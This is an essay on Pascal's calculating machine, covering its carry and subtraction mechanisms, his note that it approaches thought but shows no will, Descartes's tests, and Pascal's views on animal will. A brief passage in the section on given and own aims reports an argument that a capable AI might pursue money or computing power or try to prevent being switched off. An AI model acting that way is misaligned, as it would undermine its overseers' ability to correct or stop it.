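# Pascal's calculating machine and the claim that machines have no will

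## The arithmetic machine and what Pascal wrote about it

Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) was a French mathematician, physicist and religious writer. In 1642, at eighteen, he began work on a mechanical calculator. He called it the arithmetic machine; later writers call it the Pascaline. At his death he left a mass of papers, many of them notes for a defence of Christianity that he never finished, and editors have published them since 1670 as the *Pensées* ("Thoughts"). One of the notes compares the machine with animals. Pascal, in the *Pensées*, needed only a sentence for it:

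| French | Close English version |
|---|---|
| La machine d'arithmétique fait des effets | The arithmetic machine produces effects |
| qui approchent plus de la pensée | that come closer to thought |
| que tout ce que font les animaux ; | than anything that animals do; |
| mais elle ne fait rien | but it does nothing |
| qui puisse faire dire qu'elle a de la volonté, | that could make one say that it has will, |
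| comme les animaux. | as animals have. |

In the creatures people know best, calculating and wanting go together. A clerk who adds up a tax roll, for example, also wants his wages. Pascal had built a machine that did the clerk's sums and, as far as he could see, wanted nothing. He concluded from it that a thing can calculate without wanting anything.

### Why he built it

In 1640 Pascal's father, Étienne, moved the family to Rouen, where he supervised taxes for the crown. The job involved adding long columns of French money, which was awkward because twelve deniers made a sol and twenty sols made a livre. A clerk had to carry at twelve in the first column, at twenty in the next and at ten from there on. Blaise helped with the sums. In 1645 he dedicated the finished machine to Pierre Séguier, the chancellor of France. He explained in the dedication that the slowness of the usual methods had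 led him to look for quicker and easier help with the large calculations his father's post required.

With the dedication, Pascal published a notice to users that explains the machine's usefulness more precisely. Someone who calculates with a pen or counters has to remember the figures to carry or borrow, and forgets them when tired. The machine keeps track of them instead. Pascal wrote that the operator still needs judgement, but that the machine makes up for a weak memory and does by itself what the operator desires, without his even thinking about it. Although Pascal was selling a calculator and not doing philosophy, his description already attributes the calculating to the machine and the desire to the operator.

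His elder sister, Gilberte Périer, praised the machine more freely in her biography of him. She wrote that people could use it with infallible sureness and without knowing any rule of arithmetic. This is too generous, as trying to subtract with the machine shows. She also thought it was new to turn a science that lies wholly in the mind into a machine, which is a fair account of why it astonished people.

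Pascal made about fifty prototypes with the help of a craftsman in Rouen. In 1649 the crown gave him the exclusive right to make and sell calculating machines in France. But the machine was expensive and hard to make, and he had sold only about twenty when production stopped in 1654. Nine survive, most of them built to calculate sums of money.

### How it adds

The machine is a box with a row of spoked wheels on its lid, one for each digit, each inside a fixed ring of numbers. To enter a 6, the operator puts a stylus between the spokes at the 6 and turns the wheel clockwise until the stylus hits a stop, as on a rotary telephone. Gears then advance a display drum behind a small window by six places. The total in the windows grows as the operator dials, so there is no crank or "equals" key. A pawl (a small hinged catch) holds each wheel on its digit and stops it from turning back.

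Gears add single digits easily. Carrying is harder. If each wheel simply pushed its neighbour round, a long carry would require one finger to turn every wheel in the box at once. Pascal's solution was a weighted lever between each wheel and the next. He called it the *sautoir*, from *sauter*, to jump, and it works in this way:

1. As a wheel goes from 4 to 9, two pins attached to it lift the lever, a little at each step.
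2. As the wheel goes from 9 to 0, the second pin lets go and the lever falls under its own weight.
3. A small pawl on the falling lever kicks the next wheel forward by one place.

The lever touches neither wheel as it falls. The hand lifts it through five steps, but its fall has to move the next wheel through only one, so there is energy to spare and a long carry takes no more effort than a short one. Pascal boasted in his notice that a machine with ten thousand wheels would run as well as one with two.

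To add 999 + 1 on a machine with four decimal wheels, the operator first dials the three nines, which lifts three levers to the top. The windows read 0999. He then dials a 1 on the units wheel. That wheel passes from 9 to 0 and its lever drops, kicking the tens wheel from 9 to 0. The tens lever then drops and kicks the hundreds wheel from 9 to 0, and the hundreds lever drops and kicks the thousands wheel from 0 to 1. The windows briefly read 0990, 0900 and 0000 before settling at 1000. After the operator's one small movement to dial the 1, falling weights do the rest, and he lifted those weights himself when he dialled the nines.

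A money machine works the same way, but its denier wheel has twelve parts and its sol wheel has twenty. Adding one denier to 19 sols 11 deniers turns the denier wheel to 0, then the sol wheel to 0, and the machine shows one livre.

To clear the machine, the operator sets every wheel to its highest digit and adds 1, which sends a carry from right to left through all the wheels and leaves a row of zeros. This is the mechanism's most demanding operation, so each clearing also tests that it works.

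### How it subtracts

Since the wheels turn only one way, the machine cannot run backwards to take a number away. Pascal got round this with an old trick of arithmetic, the nines' complement. The complement of a digit is what it lacks of 9, so the complement of 4 is 5. For a number of five digits, the complement is 99999 minus that number. The trick rests on one line of algebra:

(99999 − A) + B = 99999 − (A − B)

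To subtract B from A, the operator enters the complement of A and adds B in the ordinary way, which leaves the complement of the answer in the machine. Each drum carries two rows of digits, the direct digits and their complements, and a sliding bar covers one row or the other, so the operator doesn't have to convert the result.

Here is 1648 − 725 on five decimal wheels, starting from zero.

| The operator | The machine | Direct row | Complement row |
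|---|---|---|---|
| decides to subtract, and slides the bar to uncover the complements | stands still | 00000 | 99999 |
| enters 1648 by dialling its complement, 98351 | turns the drums | 98351 | 01648 |
| dials 5 on the units wheel | adds 5 | 98356 | 01643 |
| dials 2 on the tens wheel | adds 20 | 98376 | 01623 |
| dials 7 on the hundreds wheel | adds 700 and carries 1 to the thousands | 99076 | 00923 |
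| reads off 923 | stands still | 99076 | 00923 |

The operator sees only the complement row, where 1648 shrinks to 923 as he dials. Behind the bar, 98351 + 725 has become 99076.

The machine only turns drums and carries digits, and it does both faultlessly. The operator chooses the sum, chooses which number to enter as a complement, and knows whether the figures stand for livres or for lengths of cloth. If he gets the order wrong, the machine gives no sign of the error. Suppose he enters the complement of 725, which is 99274, and then adds 1648. The true total is 100922, but the machine has no sixth wheel to hold the leading 1, so the complement row shows 99077. The answer should have been minus 923.

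Multiplication and division require even more of the operator. He multiplies by repeated addition and divides by repeated subtraction, and must count the rounds and know when to stop. Four of the surviving machines have small extra wheels above the windows, which he also sets by hand, apparently to note the count during a division. Gilberte Périer's "infallible" is right about the carrying, but her brother's notice, which separates judgement from memory, describes the whole process much better.

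Pascal's calculator fits his contemporaries' idea of an automaton less well than a watch does. Hirotsugu Yamajo (山上, 2015), in *パスカルと動物の魂* ("Pascal and the Soul of Animals"), quotes the dictionary of Antoine Furetière, who defined an automaton as a machine that has the principle of its movement within it, and gave the watch as an example. Once wound, a watch runs unattended all night. The arithmetic machine has no mainspring. It moves only when a hand moves it, and the only energy it stores comes from that hand lifting the levers a moment earlier. It was therefore more passive than a clock, although it came closer than any other machine of its day to doing a clerk's thinking.

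### The note as a document

Pascal's sentence about the machine is a note rather than a finished doctrine. According to early testimony reproduced in Gheeraert (2015), *Les Pensées dans tous leurs états*, when Pascal had a thought he did not want to forget, he wrote it on the first scrap of paper within reach, in a few words and often in half-words, because he was writing only for himself. He strung some of these papers together in bundles and titled twenty-seven of them. The note on the machine is in none of the titled bundles, so we have no heading from Pascal to show what he wanted it for.

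Editors have therefore had to decide where to put the note, and its number differs in each of the main editions: 741 in Louis Lafuma's, 340 in Léon Brunschvicg's, and part of 617 in Philippe Sellier's. In 1897, Brunschvicg sorted the papers by theme and put the note in a chapter on the philosophers, straight after Pascal's remark that a man without thought would be a stone or a brute. Anyone who reads it there will take it for a step in an argument about thought, but Brunschvicg built that argument from papers that Pascal had left in different places.

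Lafuma and Sellier keep the note with seven others, which Lafuma numbers separately (736 to 743, with the machine at 741) and Sellier prints as one fragment. They make an odd collection:

- 736: people used to bad explanations of nature refuse the good ones when somebody finds them. The example is the circulation of the blood, and why a vein swells below a ligature.
- 737: people are more easily persuaded, Pascal observes, by reasons they have found themselves than by reasons that came into other people's minds.
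- 738: a pike and a frog, from a story told by the duke of Liancourt, always do the same thing and never anything else that would show a mind.
- 739: truth is now so obscure, and falsehood so well established, that only someone who loves the truth can recognise it.
- 740: some people know the truth but stand up for it only as far as their interest goes.
- 742: a person with nothing to gain may still be lying, since some people lie for the sake of it.
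- 743: there is pleasure in being on a ship in a storm when one is certain that it will not sink, and the persecutions of the Church are like that.

In 1971 Michel Le Guern, a French scholar of Pascal, proposed an explanation for what brought these eight together. He suggested that they are all reading notes on the fifth and sixth parts of René Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* (1637), and that Pascal dictated them to Gilberte in the autumn of 1661, less than a year before he died. Yamajo reports this hypothesis with interest but does not test it.

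Half of the notes in the group fit this hypothesis very well. In the fifth part, Descartes explains the circulation of the blood, including ligatures, then discusses animals and machines and proposes his tests for telling a thinking being from an imitation. In the sixth, he says that people grasp what they discover themselves better than what they learn from others. These passages account for the notes on the vein, the self-found reasons, the pike and the frog, and the calculator, and the hypothesis is unlikely to be wrong about all of them. The remaining notes are harder to explain, since remarks about liars could come from anywhere and the ship in the storm has no obvious source in Descartes. Pascal had certainly thought about Descartes, whom he names several times in his papers, and Yamajo points out that Sellier's notes connect other fragments with Descartes's later books. But Hélène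 Bouchilloux has since revised Le Guern's general account of what Pascal owed to Descartes. The hypothesis is plausible for the note on the machine but unproven for the group as a whole.

The sentence's meaning depends on its date. If Pascal wrote it in the 1640s, as a young inventor, he would mostly be admiring his own invention. If he dictated it in 1661 with the *Discourse* open in front of him, he would be answering Descartes, who had claimed there that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and shape of a monkey from the real animal. It works rather well as a reply, since Pascal's point would be that his machine outdoes every animal at something like thought, yet we can still tell the difference because animals show will. Readers disagree about how much will he meant to grant them.

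Dictation would also mean that someone else wrote the words down. Alain Cantillon's edition of the *Pensées* separates the papers in Pascal's own hand from the rest, which Cantillon considers less reliable, so the wording is worth checking. The French has *rien qui puisse faire dire*, "nothing that could make one say". Some modern reprints drop *faire*, which changes the meaning to the machine doing nothing that "can say" it has will. The version with *faire* is the one that makes sense. Patrick Moran's transcription of Brunschvicg's text, which prints rival readings in square brackets where he found them hard to decide, has *faire* and no brackets in this sentence.

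Pascal writes that the arithmetic machine does nothing that would lead anybody to say it had a will. This is a claim about evidence, not a flat denial that the machine has a will. The difference hardly matters for a box of wheels turned with a stylus, but it would matter a good deal for a machine whose behaviour did lead people to say it had a will.

### Will, given aims and own aims

Pascal did not define his terms in the note, and the word "will" has meant many things since. In the broad sense, will (*volonté*) is the power to want, pursue or choose something. A dog straining at its lead has will in this sense, even if it cannot reflect on what it wants.

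A given aim is a goal that designers, training or users set for a system. Winning the game is a given aim for a chess program, because its programmers set it. A goal that comes out of training is also given, even if the trainers did not intend it. An own aim is a goal that a system adopts for itself and that nobody set for it. An instrumental goal is one pursued because it helps to reach another goal. For example, a chess program attacks the queen because taking it helps the program win, which is still the goal its programmers gave it. People often mistake this kind of instrumental goal for an own aim, since no programmer told the program to attack that queen in that game.

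When an operator uses the arithmetic machine to find 1648 − 725, the aim is the operator's, and the machine does not choose any of the steps towards it.

These distinctions matter to people who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence because they imply different dangers. Some conclude that if machines can have only the aims they are given, no machine will ever turn against people on its own account, and the danger comes from whoever gives the orders. Others reply that a machine that can plan could do harm without a will or any aim of its own. They argue that a capable system given an ordinary goal and left to choose the steps may go after money or computing power, or try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because these things help with nearly any goal. Both sides can accept Pascal's note and still disagree about whether to fear the machine.

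## What it means to say that a calculator comes close to thought

Pascal wrote that his machine produces effects that come closer to thought than anything animals do. He did not write that it thinks, and he used the word "effects" with some care. In fragment 577 of Lafuma's edition, he contrasts effects with causes. He says Saint Augustine saw an effect, that people take trouble for uncertain ends when they go to sea or into battle. But Augustine did not see its cause, the rule that proves them right to do so, which Pascal used to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. Pascal adds that the senses can more or less perceive effects, but only the mind can see causes.

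The total in the machine's windows is an effect in this sense, and anyone can check it. But one can't tell from the total whether reasoning produced it. To find the cause, one has to open the box, which contains wheels and falling levers.

Pascal usually means more by thought than getting answers right. In fragment 200 he writes that a drop of water is enough to kill a man, but that the man is nobler than what kills him because he knows he is dying and the universe knows nothing about it. By that standard the machine is no closer to thought than the drop of water, since it shows a result without knowing that it shows anything. Descartes's definition, which Jolibert (2020) quotes in *Animalité et humanité selon Descartes*, is broader still. It counts as thought everything that happens in us in such a way that we perceive it immediately in ourselves, including willing and sensing as well as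 understanding. Pascal can hardly have meant thought in this broad sense in his note on the machine. If willing counted as thinking, an animal that showed will would already be showing thought, and a machine without will could not easily come closer to it. "Thought" in the note must mean reasoning, or working out an answer from what one already knows.

A sum that Pascal mentions elsewhere in the *Pensées* illustrates the difference between reasoning and producing its results. He complains that he knew people who could not understand that taking four from zero leaves zero. To do this sum on a machine with five decimal wheels, the operator enters 99999, the complement of zero, and adds 4. The last carry runs off the left-hand end, and the complement row shows 99996. Most people would now say the answer is minus four. Pascal said zero, presumably because there is nothing to take four from. Both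 answers come from thinking about what subtraction means, whereas the machine shows 99996 only because it has five wheels, and with six it would show 999996. The same mechanical process gives the correct answer to 1648 − 725.

Pascal had also ruled out a thinking machine on other grounds. In fragment 199 he holds that whatever reasons in us must be spiritual, since nothing is so inconceivable as matter knowing itself. If so, no brass machine could reason, however well it calculated. But he did not get this premise from the machine, and someone who thinks that brains are matter and can reason has no cause to accept it. The distinction between effects and thinking doesn't depend on the premise, because one can believe that some material things reason and still deny that the calculator does.

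### Descartes's two tests

In *Discours de la méthode*, Descartes had already asked how to tell a machine from a thinking being. He imagined machines that looked like people and copied their actions as far as possible, and he offered two ways to recognize them as machines.

One test is conversation. Descartes concedes that a machine could utter words, even words that fit what somebody does to it, such as crying out when touched in one spot and asking a question when touched in another. But he argues that it could not arrange words in enough different ways to answer the sense of whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can.

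The other is versatility. A machine might do several things as well as any of us, or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. He argues that reason is a universal instrument, usable in all kinds of situations, while a mechanism needs a particular arrangement for each action. He thought it practically impossible to fit enough arrangements into one machine for it to handle every situation in life.

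The arithmetic machine fails both tests. It produces only numbers, so it cannot answer a clerk who asks whether the tax is fair. It can add, and an operator who knows the methods can also use it to subtract, multiply and divide, but it can do nothing else.

Pascal's machine does, however, cast doubt on Descartes's premise that a machine needs a separate arrangement for each action. Five decimal wheels can show 100,000 different numbers, so an operator could try to add 10 billion different pairs. Pascal repeated one carrying mechanism along the box instead of building an arrangement for each pair, and it works for every sum that fits. A mechanism can therefore be general within arithmetic. Descartes could reply that arithmetic is a small part of life and that nobody had a machine for the rest. But his argument requires such a machine to be practically impossible, and nobody in 1637 could know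 how many arrangements it would need.

The machine also adds more reliably than a person, but this would not have impressed Descartes. In a 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle, which Yamajo quotes, he writes that animals do many things better than people. This doesn't surprise him, because it helps to prove that they act by springs, like a clock, which tells the time better than human judgement can. The clock shows that it is only a mechanism by telling the time well and being unable to do anything else. Nor do people's errors show that they lack minds. In fragment 656, Pascal notes that he sometimes forgets a thought as he is writing it down, and that he learns as much from forgetting it as he would from the thought, because it reminds him of his weakness. A clerk who forgets to carry a digit can likewise learn to check his work.

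Descartes thought that animals fail the tests too. Jolibert sets out Descartes's answer to people who say that animals merely lack the organs for speech. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words, but they cannot show that they think what they say. People born deaf and mute lack the use of those organs, yet they invent signs and make themselves understood. The comparison is good because it separates the equipment for speech from the ability to use it. Jolibert stresses Descartes's qualification that animals do not speak "as we do", and does not take him to deny that they have any intelligence. On this reading, animals cannot combine signs into a language, and they have trouble applying skills from their usual activities to new ones.

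Descartes's tests for reason cannot rank the machine and the animals if both fail. He wanted to know whether a thing has reason, and he held that animals have none at all, rather than less than people. Pascal's claim that his machine comes *closer* to thought than animals do therefore needed a different argument.

### Why Pascal ranked animals lower

Pascal did not give that argument in the note on the machine, but one can be built from his other remarks on animals, which Yamajo brings together. The fullest, fragment 105, is about hunting animals, presumably dogs, that signal to their companions when they have found or lost the prey. Pascal argues that if mind lay behind these signals, an animal would also speak about things that matter more to it, and would say, for example, "Gnaw this cord that is hurting me and that I cannot reach." It never does, so he concludes that it signals by instinct.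 The argument assumes that a mind can put its abilities to more than one use, so that anyone who can say where the hare went can also ask to be untied.

Pascal observes in fragment 107 that a parrot wipes its beak even when the beak is clean. Descartes similarly remarked that dogs and cats scratch the earth to bury their excrement but hardly ever bury it. Vax (2009) cites this remark in *Les animaux-machines*, a comic dialogue between a Cartesian and a cat owner. Both movements continue when they serve no purpose, as they would if a spring were driving them.

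In fragment 738, Pascal remarks that the pike and the frog always do the same thing. This was a retort to the duke of Liancourt, who told the story of the pike and the frog and liked to defend the intelligence of animals.

Pascal discusses bees at greatest length in the preface he wrote in 1651 for a treatise on the vacuum. Montaigne had asked in his *Essays* whether bees could run such an orderly state without reason. Pascal took the same order as a sign that they lack reason, because the effects of reasoning increase without end, while the work of bees stays the same. He wrote that their hexagons were as exact a thousand years ago as today, and that each bee's first is as exact as its last. In his view, nature teaches bees what they need so that they do not decline, but lets them add nothing to it so that they do not exceed their limits.

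Pascal applies the same criterion to all these examples, from one bird's habit to the history of a species. By this criterion, a creature with a mind can act differently when its situation calls for it, so one that always does the same thing, useful or not, acts without a mind.

Pascal may have been wrong about animals, and he knew the case against him. Bernard Croquette found 238 places in the *Pensées* that clearly echo Montaigne's *Essays*. Eight of them draw on Montaigne's pages about animals, but as Yamajo points out, none takes up his argument that animals reason. In one of Montaigne's stories, which is uncomfortably close to the cord example, elephants bring stones and wood to fill a pit so that a trapped companion can get out. The story is hearsay from an ancient king, so it is weak evidence.

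Liancourt had a better story, about two dogs in his household that took turns to work the roasting spit. When one of them hid, the servants fetched the other. It barked, signalled with its tail for them to follow, went up to the attic and attacked the first dog, which was hiding there. "Are those clocks?" Liancourt asked Antoine Arnauld, a theologian who maintained that they were, and Arnauld could only laugh. This is also an anecdote, but if even half of it is true, the dog did roughly what Pascal said no animal does, and signalled about a grievance that had nothing to do with prey. Vax's cat owner replies to Descartes that cats bury their dirt very well where the soil is loose.

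### The machine always does the same thing too

Pascal's criterion, that fixed repetition shows the absence of mind, is awkward for his own invention. The machine adds seven and five to twelve every time, and he would have had it repaired if it ever gave thirteen. The surviving machines add just as they did in the 1650s, so they are no more inventive than bees building a hive. By this criterion, the machine has no better claim to a mind than the pike.

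Pascal could accept that, since he never credited the machine with a mind. But then he can't rank animals below it for repeating themselves, and he needs another argument. He might say that the machine gives a different, correct result for each sum, while the bee only ever builds its hexagon. Yet a hound that signals differently for prey found and prey lost is also responding to its situation, so the difference is at most one of range. Or he might say, and this is probably what he had in mind, that people need reason to add up a tax roll but not to wipe their mouths, so the machine does something we would call thinking in a person. But the same argument applies to bees, because a person would need some geometry to lay out rows of exact hexagons.

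These considerations support a modest ranking of the machine above animals. No animal that Pascal knew of could produce anything like the machine's range of correct answers in arithmetic, a subject that people master only by reasoning. But the ranking applies only to arithmetic, and Pascal chose that comparison after building an adding machine himself.

By the standard of versatility, however, a cat comes far closer to reason than the arithmetic machine does. In Vax's dialogue, a cat chased by a dog picks a route that leads to a tree, climbs to the first fork, watches until the dog has gone and walks home to its bowl. Its owner argues that nobody could have programmed that particular chase into the two animals. The Cartesian answers that God makes very good machines and that cybernetics will catch up with him. Perhaps it will, but the arithmetic machine could not have done anything the cat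 did.

Pascal gives reasons to be careful with arguments from repetition. He writes in fragment 660 that when we see an effect always happen in the same way, we infer a natural necessity, but nature often proves us wrong. According to a passage that Yamajo quotes, he also thought that people are automata as much as minds, and that habit carries the mind along without its thinking about it. A clerk adding his four-hundredth column repeats himself as faithfully as the pike does. But if somebody hands him the roll for the wrong parish, he can notice and stop, whereas the machine will add up any roll. Repetition is poor evidence until someone has changed the circumstances and watched what happens, and Pascal knew about the pike from a duke's story, not from such a test.

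### How much a right answer proves

Different causes can have the same effect, and Pascal came close to stating this general problem in fragment 109, a note about words. When two people see a body change place, both say that it has moved, and we take this as a strong reason to think that they have the same idea in mind. Pascal says this is a good bet but not conclusive, because people often draw the same conclusions from different premises.

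A calculator's correct answer is poor evidence that it reached that answer the way a person would. A clerk with a pen subtracts 725 from 1648 by borrowing from the next column, while Pascal's machine does it by adding. Both get 923, and a reader can't tell from that number which of them produced it.

A right answer is evidence of a mind only to the extent that a mind is more likely than something else to produce it. Before 1642, a correct total under a long column of money was very good evidence that somebody had reasoned. Pascal's machine weakened that evidence by providing another way to get the total. Suppose a clerk adds 95 columns in 100 correctly, a machine adds them all correctly, and each is equally likely to have done a given column. The odds are then 100 to 95 that a correct total came from the machine, while a wrong total came from the clerk.

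A poor performance does not settle the matter either. In a 1649 letter to the English philosopher Henry More, which Vax quotes, Descartes says that nobody can prove that animals think, but that nobody can prove that they don't, because the human mind cannot reach into their hearts.

Stronger evidence of thought would have to be something that a mindless mechanism was unlikely to produce. Descartes proposed conversation on any subject and competence on any occasion, though his confidence in both tests rested on a guess about how much a mechanism could do. Another possibility is to look inside the machine. That is enough for a box of wheels, but with anything more complicated one would need to know how to recognize thinking in its internal workings. Pascal offers no better test of thought in his note on the machine. After the semicolon he turns to will, and ranks animals above the machine in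 that respect.

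## What Pascal meant by will, and whether he thought animals had it

Pascal writes as though animals obviously have will, yet two people who wrote about him, both quoted by Yamajo, report that he agreed with Descartes that animals are automata. Pascal's niece Marguerite Périer recalled that he agreed with Descartes about the automaton but made fun of his "subtle matter". Adrien Baillet, Descartes's biographer, wrote that Pascal valued the opinion about automata more than anything else in Descartes's philosophy.

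Neither witness is perfect, since Marguerite was only sixteen when her uncle died, and Baillet was thirteen and may have got the story from the family years later. But Pascal's papers partly support them. He denied that hunting animals signal to each other by mind, and in fragment 84 he says of Descartes that one should explain things in a general way by shape and motion, "because that is true". But he thought it ridiculous to say which shapes and motions, and to put the machine together, because this is useless, uncertain and laborious. Marguerite's remark about subtle matter fits this acceptance of mechanism in outline and impatience with its details. Yamajo takes subtle matter to mean the fine particles that Descartes thought moved through the nerves of animals. More probably it was the matter that Descartes thought filled apparently empty space, since Pascal had spent years arguing that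 such space really was empty.

Most educated people knew the beast-machine doctrine in a simple form, which the poet La Fontaine put into verse. In the lines Vax quotes, everything in a beast happens "sans choix et par ressorts" (without choice and by springs), and the beast moves like a watch, blind and without purpose. If Pascal believed this, he could hardly have believed that animals have will, unless he meant by will something that a creature driven by springs can have.

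### Descartes, Hobbes and Pascal on the will

Suppose a hungry dog sees meat next to a man who has beaten the dog before. It starts forward, shrinks back, then starts forward again and takes the meat. Philosophers of Pascal's time would have disagreed about whether the dog willed to take it, because they meant different things by "will".

In his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes divides thought into perceiving and willing, and counts desiring, shunning, affirming, denying and doubting as kinds of willing. In the fourth of his *Meditations*, he makes the will responsible for every judgement. The understanding presents an idea, the will accepts or rejects it, and people go wrong when they accept what they have not clearly understood. A teaching text from the Académie de Nice (2016) contrasts this with the *Discourse*, where telling true from false seemed to require only attention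 to what is evident, without a second step by the will. Since willing is a kind of thought, anything that does not think has no will. On this view, the dog's hunger and fear are movements of its body that carry it to the meat as a weight moves the hands of a clock.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that animals have will because they deliberate. He describes deliberation as a succession of appetites and aversions towards the same thing, and defines will as the last of these, the one that leads straight to the act. He defines reasoning as reckoning, or adding and subtracting the consequences of names. He took both reckoning and appetite to be motions in a body, so neither needs a spiritual soul. His account allows for a machine that reckons without wanting anything, as well as a dog that has appetites but cannot reckon with names.

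This is close to what Pascal wrote about his machine, but there is no good evidence that he got it from Hobbes. Pascal joined the circle of Marin Mersenne, a friar who corresponded with both Hobbes and Descartes, at thirteen, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blaise Pascal (1623–1662)*, but a mutual acquaintance proves very little. Pascal also could not have accepted all of Hobbes's scheme, because he held that whatever reasons in us must be spiritual.

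Pascal took his idea of the will from Saint Augustine, whom he read with the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement which taught that only God's grace saves anyone. On this view, the will goes where it finds the most delight. In his *Writings on Grace*, fallen people sin because they enjoy it, and grace frees them by making them enjoy God's law more. They then choose God without fail, yet willingly, because that choice satisfies them more. In *On the Art of Persuasion*, Pascal describes the understanding and the will as two entrances by which opinions reach the soul. He says people ought to accept only what they can prove, but they nearly always believe what pleases them.

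Pascal gives the will an equally large part in the *Pensées*. In fragment 148 he writes that all men seek to be happy, including those who hang themselves, and that the will never takes the smallest step towards anything else. In the wager on God's existence, he tells the unbeliever that he has two things to stake, his reason and his will, and pairs reason with knowledge and will with happiness.

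In fragment 539, Pascal calls the will one of the chief organs of belief, although it does not form beliefs itself. Things look true or false depending on the side we look at. The will prefers one side and turns the mind away from the other, and the mind then judges by what it sees. For example, a clerk who hopes for a low total will check the entries that look too high and pass over those that look too low. He may do every sum correctly and still get the wrong total. The arithmetic machine can't make this mistake, because it has no hopes for the total.

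Pascal did not always use "will" in the same sense, though. In fragment 933 he distinguishes the three orders of flesh, mind and will. Kings and the rich are concerned with the body, scholars with the mind, and the wise with justice. Will in this sense ranks above intellect, and Pascal can't have thought that animals had it, because that would have placed them above scholars. The will in his note on the machine must be something lower, closer to appetite.

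In that note Pascal separates thought from will. The machine comes closer to thought than animals do but shows no will, whereas the animals have it. Descartes's scheme does not allow this separation. For him, really working out that 1648 − 725 is 923 includes accepting the answer, which takes an act of will, so nobody can reason without willing or will without thinking. He could still agree with the first half of Pascal's sentence by stressing the word "effects", since a machine that produces the answer without judging it to be right needs no will. The second half is harder for him to accept, if Pascal really meant that animals have will.

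### The grammar of "comme les animaux"

Whether Pascal meant that animals have a will depends on how we read the last three words of the sentence, *comme les animaux* ("like the animals"). They can attach to three different parts of the words before them.

| *Comme les animaux* goes with | What Pascal would mean |
|---|---|
| "has will" | The machine does nothing that could make one say it has will, which animals do have. |
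| "does nothing that could make one say" | The machine does nothing that could make one say it has will, whereas animals do such things. |
| the whole negative clause | The machine, just like the animals, does nothing that could make one say it has will. |

English has the same ambiguity. "She doesn't complain, like her brother" can mean either that her brother complains or that he doesn't. A translator who writes "as animals have" has chosen the reading in the first line of the table.

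Pascal's wording counts against the reading that animals have no more will than the machine, which would remove the puzzle by making him a faithful Cartesian. French has an ordinary phrase for "no more than", *non plus que*, which Pascal did not use. Descartes uses it in the fifth part of the *Discourse*, where he attacks the belief that people have nothing to fear or hope for after this life, "non plus que les mouches et les fourmis" (flies and ants). If Michel Le Guern is right that Pascal's note is a comment on those pages, Pascal had the phrase in front of him. He has also just said that the machine outdoes the animals in one respect, so "but" leads the reader to expect a respect in which it does not. The comma before *comme* doesn't support either reading, since a secretary or an editor may have added it.

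The choice between the other two readings is harder. Either Pascal asserts that animals have will, or he asserts only that they do things that make people say so, perhaps wrongly. In fragment 199 he complains about one such mistaken way of speaking, writing that nearly all philosophers talk about bodies as though they were minds. They claim that bodies long for their centre, flee their own destruction, fear the void, and have inclinations and sympathies, "all things that belong only to minds".

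Pascal had helped to correct the belief that nature abhors a vacuum, which people had used to explain why mercury stays up in a glass tube closed at the top. In 1648 he had his brother-in-law carry such a tube up the Puy de Dôme, a mountain in central France. The mercury stood lower at the summit, where less air was pressing on it, and the weight of the air explained what people had put down to nature's aversion. Somebody who says that a dog wants its meat might be making the same mistake, crediting the dog with a desire when its behavior has a physical explanation.

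### Signs that Pascal's animals want things

The grammar does not settle the matter, but Pascal's other remarks help. The animals in his papers often want something. In a note on glory in *Les Pensées*, he says that a horse does not admire its companion. Horses do compete in a race, but nothing comes of it. In the stable, the heaviest and worst-built horse won't give up its oats to the winner, as men would like others to do for them. The joke works only if the horses want to win and want their oats, and lack only vanity.

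The hunting animal in fragment 105 wants something too, namely to be rid of the cord that hurts it. Pascal counts this among the things it cares about more than the prey ("où il a plus d'affection"). Yamajo thinks Pascal is denying animals affection as well as thought, since both would come from the mind. This reading is hard to reconcile with the French, which puts the animal's plea for help in the conditional but its caring in the present tense, as a plain fact. Pascal's argument also depends on the animal caring, because if the cord did not matter to it, its failure to complain would prove nothing about its mind.

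Elsewhere Pascal describes a war in every human being between reason and the passions. Some people tried to end it by giving up their passions and becoming gods, and others by giving up reason and becoming brute beasts, but neither group succeeded. On this account, a man who lost his reason and kept his passions would be a brute beast, and passions are a kind of wanting. Pascal also writes that one judges a dog's nature by what dogs generally do, and mentions their *animum arcendi*, which means something like a disposition to keep intruders off and seems to refer to the watchdog's instinct.

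Even "instinct", the word he uses to deny animals a mind, suggests more than clockwork. Yamajo cites the French Academy's dictionary of 1694, which defines it as a feeling or movement that nature has given animals to tell good things from bad. The dictionary appeared thirty years after Pascal's death, but if he used the word in roughly this way, then an animal that acts by instinct is drawn to some things and avoids others, which is will in the broad sense, without any reasoning.

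In a note on the senses, Pascal comes closest to explaining how an automaton could want anything. He writes that people are astonished to hear that heat is only the movement of some small globules, and that pleasure is only a "ballet des esprits". The *esprits* are the fine particles that Descartes and others believed ran through the nerves. Pascal says this seems mysterious to us but is as crude as being hit by a stone, because it always comes down to something touching a nerve. If pleasure is a movement in the nerves, and the will goes where pleasure is greatest, a body might have both pleasure and will without a mind. A dog would take meat because the pull towards it was stronger than the pull away. Pascal's ideas could support this conclusion, but he never draws it, and in *On the Art of Persuasion* he treats the will as a power of the soul.

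In fragment 821, Pascal writes that people are automata as much as minds, and that proofs convince only the mind. Nobody has proved that there will be a tomorrow or that we shall die, he says, yet custom makes people believe these things as firmly as anything. His advice to the unbeliever in the wager follows from this. The man's passions keep him from believing, so he should behave like a believer, taking holy water and having masses said. This will make him believe, Pascal writes, "et vous abêtira" ("and will make a beast of you"). Yamajo (2012) argues in *Pascal et la vie terrestre* that, for Pascal, man is a body at least as much as a mind and has followed the desires of the flesh more than those of the spirit since Adam's fall. Pascal says in fragment 117 that human nature is now like that of the animals.

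The automaton in these passages is a living body with habits and leanings that can be trained by repetition. This makes Marguerite Périer's testimony much less of a problem, because Pascal could call animals automata in this sense without denying that they want food. It does not prove that he thought animals had will, however, since human beings also have a soul, and the wanting could belong to that.

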